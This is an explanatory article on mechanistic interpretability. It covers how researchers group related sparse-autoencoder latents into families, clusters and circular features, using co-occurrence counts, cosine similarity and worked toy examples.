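# Grouping Related Features in Neural Networks Without One Neuron per Feature

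## Features, neurons and why they do not match one to one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by examining its internal parts. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog or the use of French. In the simplest picture, each number in the vector belongs to one neuron, a single unit of the network, and each neuron represents one feature. If this were true, researchers could explain a network by labelling its neurons.

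Features and neurons match one to one only in part. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit with one recognisable trigger is called monosemantic. A single concept may also depend on many neurons at once. One response is to interpret several related units together, as a feature family, instead of looking for the one right unit. The main question is then what counts as "related", which has more than one answer.

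### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions overlap slightly.

Two neurons can represent three features if few of the features occur at once, a condition called sparsity. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1 in a plane whose axes are the values of the two neurons, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation vector is the first arrow. Measuring that vector along each arrow gives 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, because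 the value of each neuron depends on at least two features. If all three features occur together at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so the features cannot be recovered.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the SAE is a latent, with an encoder that decides when the latent fires and a decoder direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. For an activation vector $x$ the computation runs

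$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \mathrm{Act}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent. The score $z_i$ measures how far $x$ points along row $i$, shifted by the constants $b$, called biases. The function Act turns most scores into zeros. The decoder multiplies the direction of each latent that is still positive by its activation $a_i$ and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The width of the SAE, which is its number of latents, usually exceeds the number of entries in $x$. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

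Two rules for Act matter most here. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero: $a_i = \max(z_i, 0)$. Training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second charges for activation. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that without the second term an SAE could simply memorise its training data and separate nothing. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The Top-K rule keeps only the $k$ largest scores, applies ReLU to those, and sets all others to zero, so it needs no charge for activation. The average number of latents that fire on one input is called L0.

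Suppose five latents have scores of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 on an input. Under ReLU, the first three fire. Under Top-K with $k = 2$, only the first two do, and the third stays at zero although its score is positive. A ReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary, whereas whether a Top-K latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting regions as half-spaces for ReLU and wedges for Top-K, and argues that each architecture can therefore find only concepts of a matching shape.

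SAEs separate some of the features that neurons mix. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and uncovered curve detectors that had not been found among individual neurons. SAEs do not, however, produce one latent for each human concept.

### Reading a latent through the inputs that activate it

A decoder direction is a column of numbers, so researchers can't tell just by looking at it that it represents, say, "canine". Instead, they run a large body of text or images through the network, collect the inputs on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what those inputs have in common. This remains the most straightforward method. Shu and colleagues also describe output-side methods, which list the words whose output embeddings lie closest to the latent's direction.

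Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in the revised version of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, take this practice at its word. If a set of examples settles what a latent means, they argue, then the set is the right object to study. The activation region of latent $i$ is the set of all inputs on which it fires,

$$N_i = \{x : a_i(x) > 0\},$$

and the joint region of several latents is the set of inputs on which all of them fire, the intersection of their activation regions. One advantage over directions is easy to see from the encoder equation: change only the bias, and the same direction picks out more inputs or fewer. The direction alone does not fix what the latent detects.

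The region also contains far more than the top examples, so a label based on those examples can mislead. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that fires on most tokens beginning with S. Anyone who read its strongest examples would label it "starts with S", but it does not fire on the token "short".

This invented example shows how inputs relate to latents. It has eight input words and five latents, and a cross marks each word on which a latent fires.

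| | animal | canine | cat | pet | vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | × | × | | × | |
| wolf | × | × | | | |
| tabby | × | | × | × | |
| tiger | × | | × | | |
| goldfish | × | | | × | |
| jaguar | × | | × | | × |
| truck | | | | | × |
| bus | | | | | × |

Each row shows the latents that are active for one input. "Jaguar" names both a cat and a make of car, and it activates the animal, cat and vehicle latents, so no single latent accounts for it. Each column shows the activation region of one latent. A region can hold several kinds of thing, as the pet region does with a dog, a cat and a fish. The joint region of cat and pet contains only tabby. The eight inputs have 17 crosses in total, so the L0, the average number of active latents per input, is about 2.1. Under a Top-K rule with $k = 2$, poodle, tabby and jaguar would each lose a cross.

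Three terms describe how such columns relate to each other, or fail to.

Two features form a hierarchy when one, the child, never occurs without the other, the parent. "Canine", "cat" and "pet" are all children of "animal" here, because every word that activates one of them also activates "animal".

Feature splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more narrower latents in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found two such latents for the letter L, one for tokens that start with a lowercase l and one for tokens that start with a capital L.

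Feature absorption occurs when a parent feature's latent does not activate on some of the child feature's inputs because the child's latent already includes the parent's direction. Training for sparsity encourages this because one active latent can then represent both features. In the table, absorption would appear as a blank under "animal" in the row for "wolf".

### Three senses of "related"

Latents can be related because they fire on the same inputs. The cat and pet latents both fire on "tabby", and the canine and pet latents both fire on "poodle". It is harder to say how much overlap should count. The cat and vehicle latents also share an input, but only because one English word has two meanings. If any shared input were enough, the definition would put them in the same family.

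Latents can also be related because their decoder directions are similar. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table doesn't show this similarity, because two SAEs could produce the same crosses with quite different decoder directions.

Latents can also be related by falling under a common broader feature. No word in the table activates both canine and cat, so a method that counts joint firing finds no connection between them, although most people would immediately call them related. They are connected through animal, whose activation region contains both of theirs. Concept lattices, which order sets of inputs and the latents they share by inclusion, are built for this third sense of relatedness.

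Joint firing and similarity of direction do not always go together, as Chanin and colleagues showed in an experiment on artificial data. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on sums of those directions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they changed the data so that feature 1 could occur only when feature 0 did. These two features now often occurred together, though their directions were still perpendicular. The trained latents showed the opposite pattern. One fired on feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent. The other fired on feature 1, and its decoder direction was the sum of both features' directions. The two latents therefore never fire together, but if the sum contains equal parts, their directions are 45 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Grouping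 this dictionary by direction would find the pair, but grouping it by joint firing would miss it. A relation between latents may thus be a product of how the SAE was trained and need not reflect the same relation in the data.

### The view that mixed neurons are coherent

All of this assumes that someone can tell a mixed unit from a clean one. The pet latent fires on one dog, one cat and one fish, but does not fire on the wolf or the tiger. An observer whose language has no word for pets would see an arbitrary mixture, even though the three animals are all pets.

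Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people are often in this observer's position. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so that some concepts belong only to machines, and they propose new words for those concepts. They would give a new name even to a neuron that tracks sentiment fairly well, as a reminder that what it tracks probably differs systematically from human sentiment. Their best evidence that such concepts exist and can be learned comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a simpler example. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics finds a direction whose activation rises when a system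 gets warmer, and sometimes also when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic, although it tracks a single quantity, entropy.

Researchers disagree about whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects one feature or several. The LessWrong post *what are polysemantic neurons* sets out the older argument that it detects several. If the neuron detected a shared property such as sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate it, but researchers generated many images that excite neurons of this sort and found only cats and cars. This result rules out sleekness, but not a property that cat faces and car fronts share and ferrets lack. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) proposes that the neuron detects a shape common to both. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire,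 helped to establish the original evidence for superposition in vision models and now thinks the field misread it. In this account, most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7 percent had two related jobs. The essay acknowledges that these shares depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. The second point is a large concession because it is the question in dispute. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026),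 agrees that most neurons have one dominant role but acknowledges that some are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly avoid the problem by asking what a neuron contributes to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks mixed if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which also begins the tool's name, John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

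Some work questions how well individual neurons serve as units of explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts help estimate how much reading a neuron-level explanation would take, but not whether each neuron makes sense. The inneratom-ai group had not yet tested the 90 percent figure when it published on 28 November 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports mixed results for transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes. Many of their learned features are effectively single neurons. The remaining features vary from one training run to the next, but they include many interpretable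 concepts that individual neurons do not capture.

This dispute matters less for grouping than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues treat the cat-and-car neuron as one activation region for which English has no name, so it can be both polysemantic relative to a human vocabulary and coherent in itself. Rows and columns like those in the table can be drawn up for neurons as well as for latents, although their experiments cover only SAEs. Even if every unit in a dictionary were perfectly coherent, a poodle would still activate three of them.

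## Grouping features that fire together

The most direct way to decide which latents belong together is to count how often they activate together, as three latents in the example table do on the word "poodle". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye et al., 2024) introduced a way to turn these counts into groups called feature families. Each family lies within one SAE and has a parent latent, which fires often and represents a broad concept, and several child latents, which fire less often and represent narrower ones.

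Their inputs were abstracts of scientific papers, about 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning. An OpenAI model converted each abstract into an embedding, a single vector representing the whole text. The group then trained separate Top-K SAEs on each field's embeddings. Because each abstract has only one vector, two latents count as firing together when they fire on the same abstract, even if one topic comes up in its first sentence and the other in its last.

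### From counts to families

The procedure starts by throwing latents away. One language model labels each latent from the abstracts that activate it most, another uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on other abstracts, and only latents with accurate labels go forward. For every remaining pair of latents $i$ and $j$, O'Neill and colleagues compute two sums over all abstracts $x$:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_x A_i(x)\,A_j(x), \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_x a_i(x)\,a_j(x).$$

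Here $A_i(x)$ is 1 if latent $i$ fires on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, while $a_i(x)$ is its activation. Each entry of the co-occurrence matrix $C$ therefore counts the abstracts on which a pair of latents both fire. The activation-similarity matrix $D$ gives more weight to abstracts on which both fire strongly. The families come from $C$ alone, and $D$ is a check afterwards.

Raw counts favour busy latents, because a latent that fires on half of all abstracts shares many of them with everything else. The remedy is to divide by $f_i$, the number of abstracts on which latent $i$ fires:

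$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the share of latent $i$'s inputs on which latent $j$ also fires, and it depends on which latent comes first. In the eight-word table, canine always fires with animal, a share of 1, but animal fires with canine on only two of its six words, a share of 1/3. Shares below a threshold τ, which O'Neill and colleagues set at 0.1, count as zero.

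This leaves a graph, with latents as points and shares as the strengths of the links between them. The algorithm then takes a maximum spanning tree of the graph, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop. Each link becomes an arrow from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A latent with no incoming arrow is a root, and a family consists of a root and every latent you can reach from it by following the arrows.

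A spanning tree needs one weight per pair, so we use the larger of the two shares. In the eight-word example, animal links to canine, cat and pet with a weight of 1 each. Canine and pet share "poodle", which gives their link a weight of 0.5, but the tree leaves it out because it would close a loop. The vehicle latent shares only "jaguar" with animal and with cat, so each of those links has a weight of 1/3. This one ambiguous word is enough to bring vehicle into the tree when τ is 0.1, but when τ is 0.4 vehicle stays out and the family is animal with its children canine, cat and pet.

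The tree has lost a real link between canine and pet. To recover such links, O'Neill and colleagues remove the parents, build a new tree from the remaining latents, and repeat, for three rounds in total. In the example (with τ at 0.4), removing animal restores the canine–pet link, and pet becomes the parent because it fires on three words while canine fires on two. Repetition also produces near-copies of earlier families, so the algorithm drops one of two families when the latents they share make up more than 60 percent of their combined membership. The two families here share two of four latents, so the algorithm keeps both. Three rounds were enough in practice, since few new families appeared after that.

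One family from the largest astrophysics SAE groups latents for machine-learning methods that astronomers use, including deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

### Why a family's block is mostly empty

If families are real clusters, reordering $C$ so that the members of each family are adjacent should produce blocks of high counts along the diagonal. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much higher the values are inside the blocks than outside, for both matrices. They also compared how often children fire with their parent to how often children fire with each other.

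| Abstracts | Latents (k) | Family size | Parent–child ÷ child–child | Inside ÷ outside, counts (C) | Inside ÷ outside, strengths (D) | Share of latents in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 (16) | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.36 |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 (32) | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 0.31 |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 (64) | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 (16) | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
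| Machine learning | 6,144 (32) | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| Machine learning | 9,216 (64) | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 0.41 |

A "clean" family is one whose shared label predicts its activations well.

Much of each block is close to empty because children seldom fire together, since an abstract about one narrow topic is usually not about its neighbour too. A family with $m$ children contains $m$ parent–child pairs and $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of children. With five children, ten of the fifteen pairs are between children, so two thirds of the block is close to empty. An algorithm that searched for sets of latents that all fire together would split up such a family, which is a good reason to use a tree.

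Ratios above 1 in the columns for $C$ partly result from the method, since the algorithm chose the families from the same counts. The low values are more informative. In the largest machine-learning SAE, children fire with their parent only 1.22 times as often as with each other, which barely supports calling it a parent. In the smallest one, the strengths inside the blocks are slightly lower than those outside. The blocks in $C$ are weakest in the largest SAE for both fields, but width and $k$ increase together in these comparisons, so the table can't separate their effects.

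The empty blocks may also explain a result from a search experiment. O'Neill and colleagues turned whole families of features up or down in the embedding of a search query and compared the effect with that of rewording the query. Turning a family down worked better than rewording, but turning one up did not. They suggest that a query about a broad concept doesn't need all the narrow child features at once.

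### Measures of firing together

The normalised share is one of many ways to score a pair. Jaccard similarity divides the number of inputs that activate both latents by the number that activate at least one. Simple matching is the fraction of all inputs on which the two latents agree, whether both fire or both stay silent. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros:

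$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}},$$

where $m_{11}$ counts the inputs on which both fire, $m_{00}$ those on which neither does, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ those on which only one does. For animal and canine this gives $(2 \cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 0)/\sqrt{6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 6} = 4/12$, or +0.33.

| Pair | Shared words | Share of first latent's words | Share of second latent's words | Jaccard | Simple matching | Phi |
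|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, canine | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.33 |
| canine, pet | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.63 | +0.15 |
| cat, pet | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| cat, vehicle | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| canine, cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.45 |
| canine, vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.45 |

Only the two share columns preserve the direction of the relation between animal and canine. Jaccard, simple matching and phi each give a single number for the pair, which doesn't show which feature is the parent. Simple matching also counts inputs where neither feature fires as agreement, which inflates its scores. It ranks canine and pet above animal and canine here, and it would score nearly any pair close to 1 in a real SAE, where almost every latent is inactive on almost every input.

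The last two rows are identical in every column, although canine and cat are siblings while canine and vehicle are unrelated. No measure computed from two latents at a time can separate these pairs. Only the link through their parent, animal, separates them, because animal fires on every cat word but on only one vehicle word. The rows for cat–pet and cat–vehicle are also identical, but animal helps less there because it fires on both of the shared words, "tabby" and "jaguar".

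### Lobes: thousands of latents at a time

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used co-occurrence to look for much larger groups. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a big public collection of text, through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired at layer 12. Two latents co-occurred if both had activations above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. The researchers scored every pair and then applied spectral clustering, which treats the scores as link strengths in a network. The method places strongly linked latents near each other in a new space and divides them into a number of clusters that the researcher picks in advance. Li and colleagues call these clusters lobes, by analogy with the brain.

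With two lobes, the latents split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third lobe mainly splits the prose half into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues compared five measures, including Jaccard, simple matching and phi, and all five recovered the lobe for code and mathematics. They then tested whether the lobes, computed without any information about direction, line up with the latents' decoder directions. First, they clustered the latents again by cosine similarity and measured how much the two clusterings agree. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction and scored it on latents it had not seen. Lobes based on phi matched the directions best on both tests. As baselines, they shuffled the cluster labels in the first test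 and replaced the directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines, respectively.

Those figures rule out chance, but they are a poor guide to how close the match is. With 16,000 latents, even a loose match falls far outside the range that shuffling produces. O'Neill and colleagues looked for blocks in the decoder weights of their own SAEs and found none. A lobe also differs greatly from a family of six. It indicates what kind of document the model is reading, and it groups thousands of latents with unrelated meanings.

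### Clusters on a single token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in a LessWrong post, narrowed the window to one token. They studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and for GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI language model, and linked latents by Jaccard similarity. They raised the threshold for a link until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone. A small fraction formed clusters, which became fewer and smaller as the SAEs got wider. One possible reason, they suggest, is that a small SAE might need to combine a "red" latent with a "circle" latent, while a large one has room for a latent for red circles.

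The clusters are the best evidence here that some latents need to be read together. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, seven latents respond to the seven days of the week, and all seven link to an eighth, which Clarke and colleagues call the hub. The hub fires alongside any of the day latents when the token has no space in front of it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. This role becomes clear when the hub is read with its cluster, whereas its strongest examples alone make it look like a second latent for Tuesday. In a plot of the cluster's activations, the days also form a ring in their correct order.

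The day latents resemble the child features that O'Neill and colleagues describe, since each responds to its own day and they connect through the hub. But the hub marks a detail of spelling rather than a broader concept, so an algorithm that treated every well-connected latent as a parent would misclassify it.

A cluster in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its hub fires on all of these phrases, and separate latents respond to "some of" and "all of". When both of these fire with the hub, the phrase tends to mean something in between, such as "most of". Other clusters seem to arise from ambiguity. One latent in GPT2-Small responds to "how" as a question and another to "how" as a degree ("how difficult this is"), and both fire when the phrase could be read either way. Clarke and colleagues add that most latents in their clusters still make sense individually, so the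 hub for the days is an exception.

### Where the counts mislead

A latent that fires on nearly every input co-occurs with nearly every other latent. Clarke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens in Gemma-2-2B because many latents fired together on the one that opens each text, creating so many strong links that the threshold search settled on a very high value. O'Neill and colleagues' rule for arrows is vulnerable to the same problem, because it makes the latent that fires more often the parent, regardless of what the two latents mean. Using activation strengths instead of counts may not help much. *PolySAE* (2026) reports that in a standard Top-K SAE, the covariance between latents' activations correlates at 0.82 with how often the latents co-occur.

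Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose a statistical correction. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which assigns a probability to every pattern of firing:

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if latent $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The term $h_i$ absorbs how often the latent fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ then measures the direct link between two latents once the model has accounted for all the others. A busy latent gets a large $h_i$ and weak couplings, so it no longer ties everything together.

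The couplings can also be negative, and Bhalla and colleagues put latents in the same group when the coupling is strong in either direction. This suits concepts such as temperature or the days of the week, where each latent fires for only a few values. They tested five measures on nine latents from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a conditional share like the one O'Neill and colleagues used separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity of decoder direction and correlation of activation strengths both failed to separate them. The test was very small, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training as a workaround.

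The share of a dictionary's latents that belong to any group depends on the thresholds and clustering rules. O'Neill and colleagues place between 23 and 41 percent of latents in clean families, and Clarke and colleagues leave most latents isolated. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model trained on data from single cells, and links latents that co-occur more often than their frequencies predict. A community-detection algorithm then sorts at least 96 percent of each layer's active latents into modules, with 141 modules in total across 18 layers. These studies differ in their rules as well as their models and data, so none of the percentages is a reliable measure of how organised a network is.

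Comparisons between SAEs are more robust. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) built parent–child graphs for SAEs trained on image embeddings, using the probability that one latent fires given that another does. Very high thresholds shrank the graphs noticeably, but the differences between types of SAE stayed much the same.

Features can also fire together because they share a topic rather than a meaning. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes groups of latents for sports, clinical studies and family that follow the subject of a text. This criterion would group a latent for referees with one for stadiums, although neither is a kind of the other. Topic has more influence as the window gets longer. Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens and found groups that matched genres of document. O'Neill and colleagues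 probably benefited from using abstracts, which are short and usually stick to one subject, but they still found low-quality families that looked mostly spurious.

Even with a narrow window, features can still be grouped because they share a word or look alike. In one of Grandien and colleagues' graphs, a latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The embeddings came from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and the captions use the same word for very different things. Another graph places angels under birds, probably because both have wings.

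Co-activation also misses some real relations. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for the number words from "two" to "ten" that lacks the latent for "one", and a cluster for the months that lacks the latent for May. Both missing latents exist, but they rarely fire with the others. In experiments on artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its SAE training algorithm stops recovering features once they co-occur too often. Such features may never get their own latents, so their co-activation can't be counted.

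Clarke and colleagues suspect feature absorption in the case of "one", and absorption is especially damaging to counts. Suppose the canine latent takes over the animal direction for "wolf", and animal stops firing on that word. The share of canine's inputs on which animal also fires falls from 1 to 1/2, and phi drops from +0.33 to −0.15. With just one cross missing, parent and child appear to fire together less often than chance. If canine absorbed "poodle" as well, the two latents would share no inputs, and nothing in the counts would indicate that dogs are animals. Grandien and colleagues also report a softer form of absorption, in which both latents fire but a strong child goes with a weak parent. This would distort a matrix such as $D$ even where the counts in $C$ are intact.

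## Grouping features that point in similar directions

Decoder directions are part of the SAE's weights, so they stay the same whatever the input, and researchers can compare every pair of latents without running the model. Counting which latents fire together takes a large body of text or images, and the counts depend on which inputs are used. Direction can also link latents that never fire together. Canine and cat share no word in the eight-word table, so no pairwise count connects them, but their decoder directions may still be close.

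### From angles to clusters

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two directions by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

Suppose activation vectors have only three entries, and the decoder directions are (2, 2, 1) for canine, (2, 1, 2) for cat and (1, −2, 2) for vehicle. Each direction has length 3, so the cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by 9. This is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.89 for canine and cat, (2 − 2 + 4)/9 ≈ 0.44 for cat and vehicle, and (2 − 4 + 2)/9 = 0 for canine and vehicle.

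The simplest way to group latents from these numbers is to link every pair above a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. At a threshold of 0.5, canine and cat form a cluster without vehicle. At 0.4, vehicle joins the cluster because it links to cat, even though it is perpendicular to canine. This chaining is unwanted here, but some real groups depend on it.

A high cosine is less likely to occur by chance in a space with more dimensions. Activation vectors in GPT2-Small have 768 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.07 of zero. A cosine of 0.44 would be far higher than expected by chance.

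HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, does not rely on one threshold for the whole dictionary. It first measures how isolated each latent is by its distance to, for example, its third-nearest neighbour, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. If two latents are closer together than the larger of their two neighbour distances, it raises the distance between them to that value, which pushes isolated latents further away. It then joins all the latents with the shortest possible tree and cuts the links from longest to shortest, splitting the dictionary into smaller and smaller pieces. It ignores pieces below a minimum size, keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances, and labels everything else as noise.

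Analysts often combine HDBSCAN with UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays the points out in a few dimensions so that linked points stay close. They either run HDBSCAN on this map or cluster the original directions and use the map only for display. One set of HDBSCAN settings for GPT2-Small uses a minimum cluster size of 3, a density estimate based on 3 neighbours, and no further splitting below a distance of 0.3, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.7.

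The clusters are easy to interpret. In GPT2-Small, one cluster contains 17 latents for compass directions, such as "northern" and "southern". Another has five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a third covers the days of the week and "yesterday". But most latents are not in any cluster. In Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labels more than 90 percent of latents as noise at every layer, and even in the best layer of GPT2-Small it clusters only about 35 percent.

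UMAP can also show clusters that don't exist in the original data. It is designed to preserve neighbourhoods rather than distances, and it gives each point its own scale, so the size of a cluster and the gap around it mean little. With few neighbours per point, even random data can appear clustered. HDBSCAN looks for differences in density, so on a UMAP projection it may find clusters that the projection created. Running the same steps on random directions would show how many clusters to expect by chance.

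Latents can also divide by direction into much coarser groups. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used UMAP to order latents by the parts of activation space that their encoder rows use, and found two loosely separated groups, the smaller with about a quarter of the latents. Latents in the smaller group each respond to fewer than about 100 different tokens, while some in the larger group respond to as many as 1,000. The division therefore reflects the variety of a latent's triggers more than their subject.

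### A circle that no single latent represents

A single direction can represent how strongly something is present, but not a position on a circle, which takes two numbers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of latents that together represent such a quantity.

They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it doesn't break down in either of two ways. One is separation into independent parts: a place has a latitude and a longitude, but knowing one tells you little about the other. The other is a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for separate breeds of dog. Real data seldom pass or fail such tests exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for a cloud of points $f$:

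$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\Pr\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the value of $I(a;b)$, which measures how much one of a point's two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, reveals about the other, after the rotation that makes them most nearly independent. The mixture index $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. A circle scores high on $S$ because a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position however the circle is rotated. It scores low on $M_\varepsilon$ because no narrow band holds most of its points.

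The search begins by clustering latents by cosine similarity. For GPT2-Small, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters. An SAE for the larger model Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents, too many for spectral clustering, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

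They then ran text through the model and reconstructed each activation vector using only the latents in one cluster, skipping inputs where none of those latents fired. Finally, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the reconstructions onto their main axes of variation, and computed the two scores.

In GPT2-Small, the days of the week form a circle in the correct order, as do the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B has circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third components because the first tracks intensity, and the full shape is closer to a cone.

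Of the 1,000 GPT2-Small clusters, the clusters for days, months and years rank 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The ranking depends somewhat on how the scores are combined, and another method puts the months cluster at 105th. Engels and colleagues also inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by hand and found no other obviously interesting irreducible features. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by their clustering method.

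A circle in a plot might not affect the model's output, so Engels and colleagues tested it with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the layer's entire activation.

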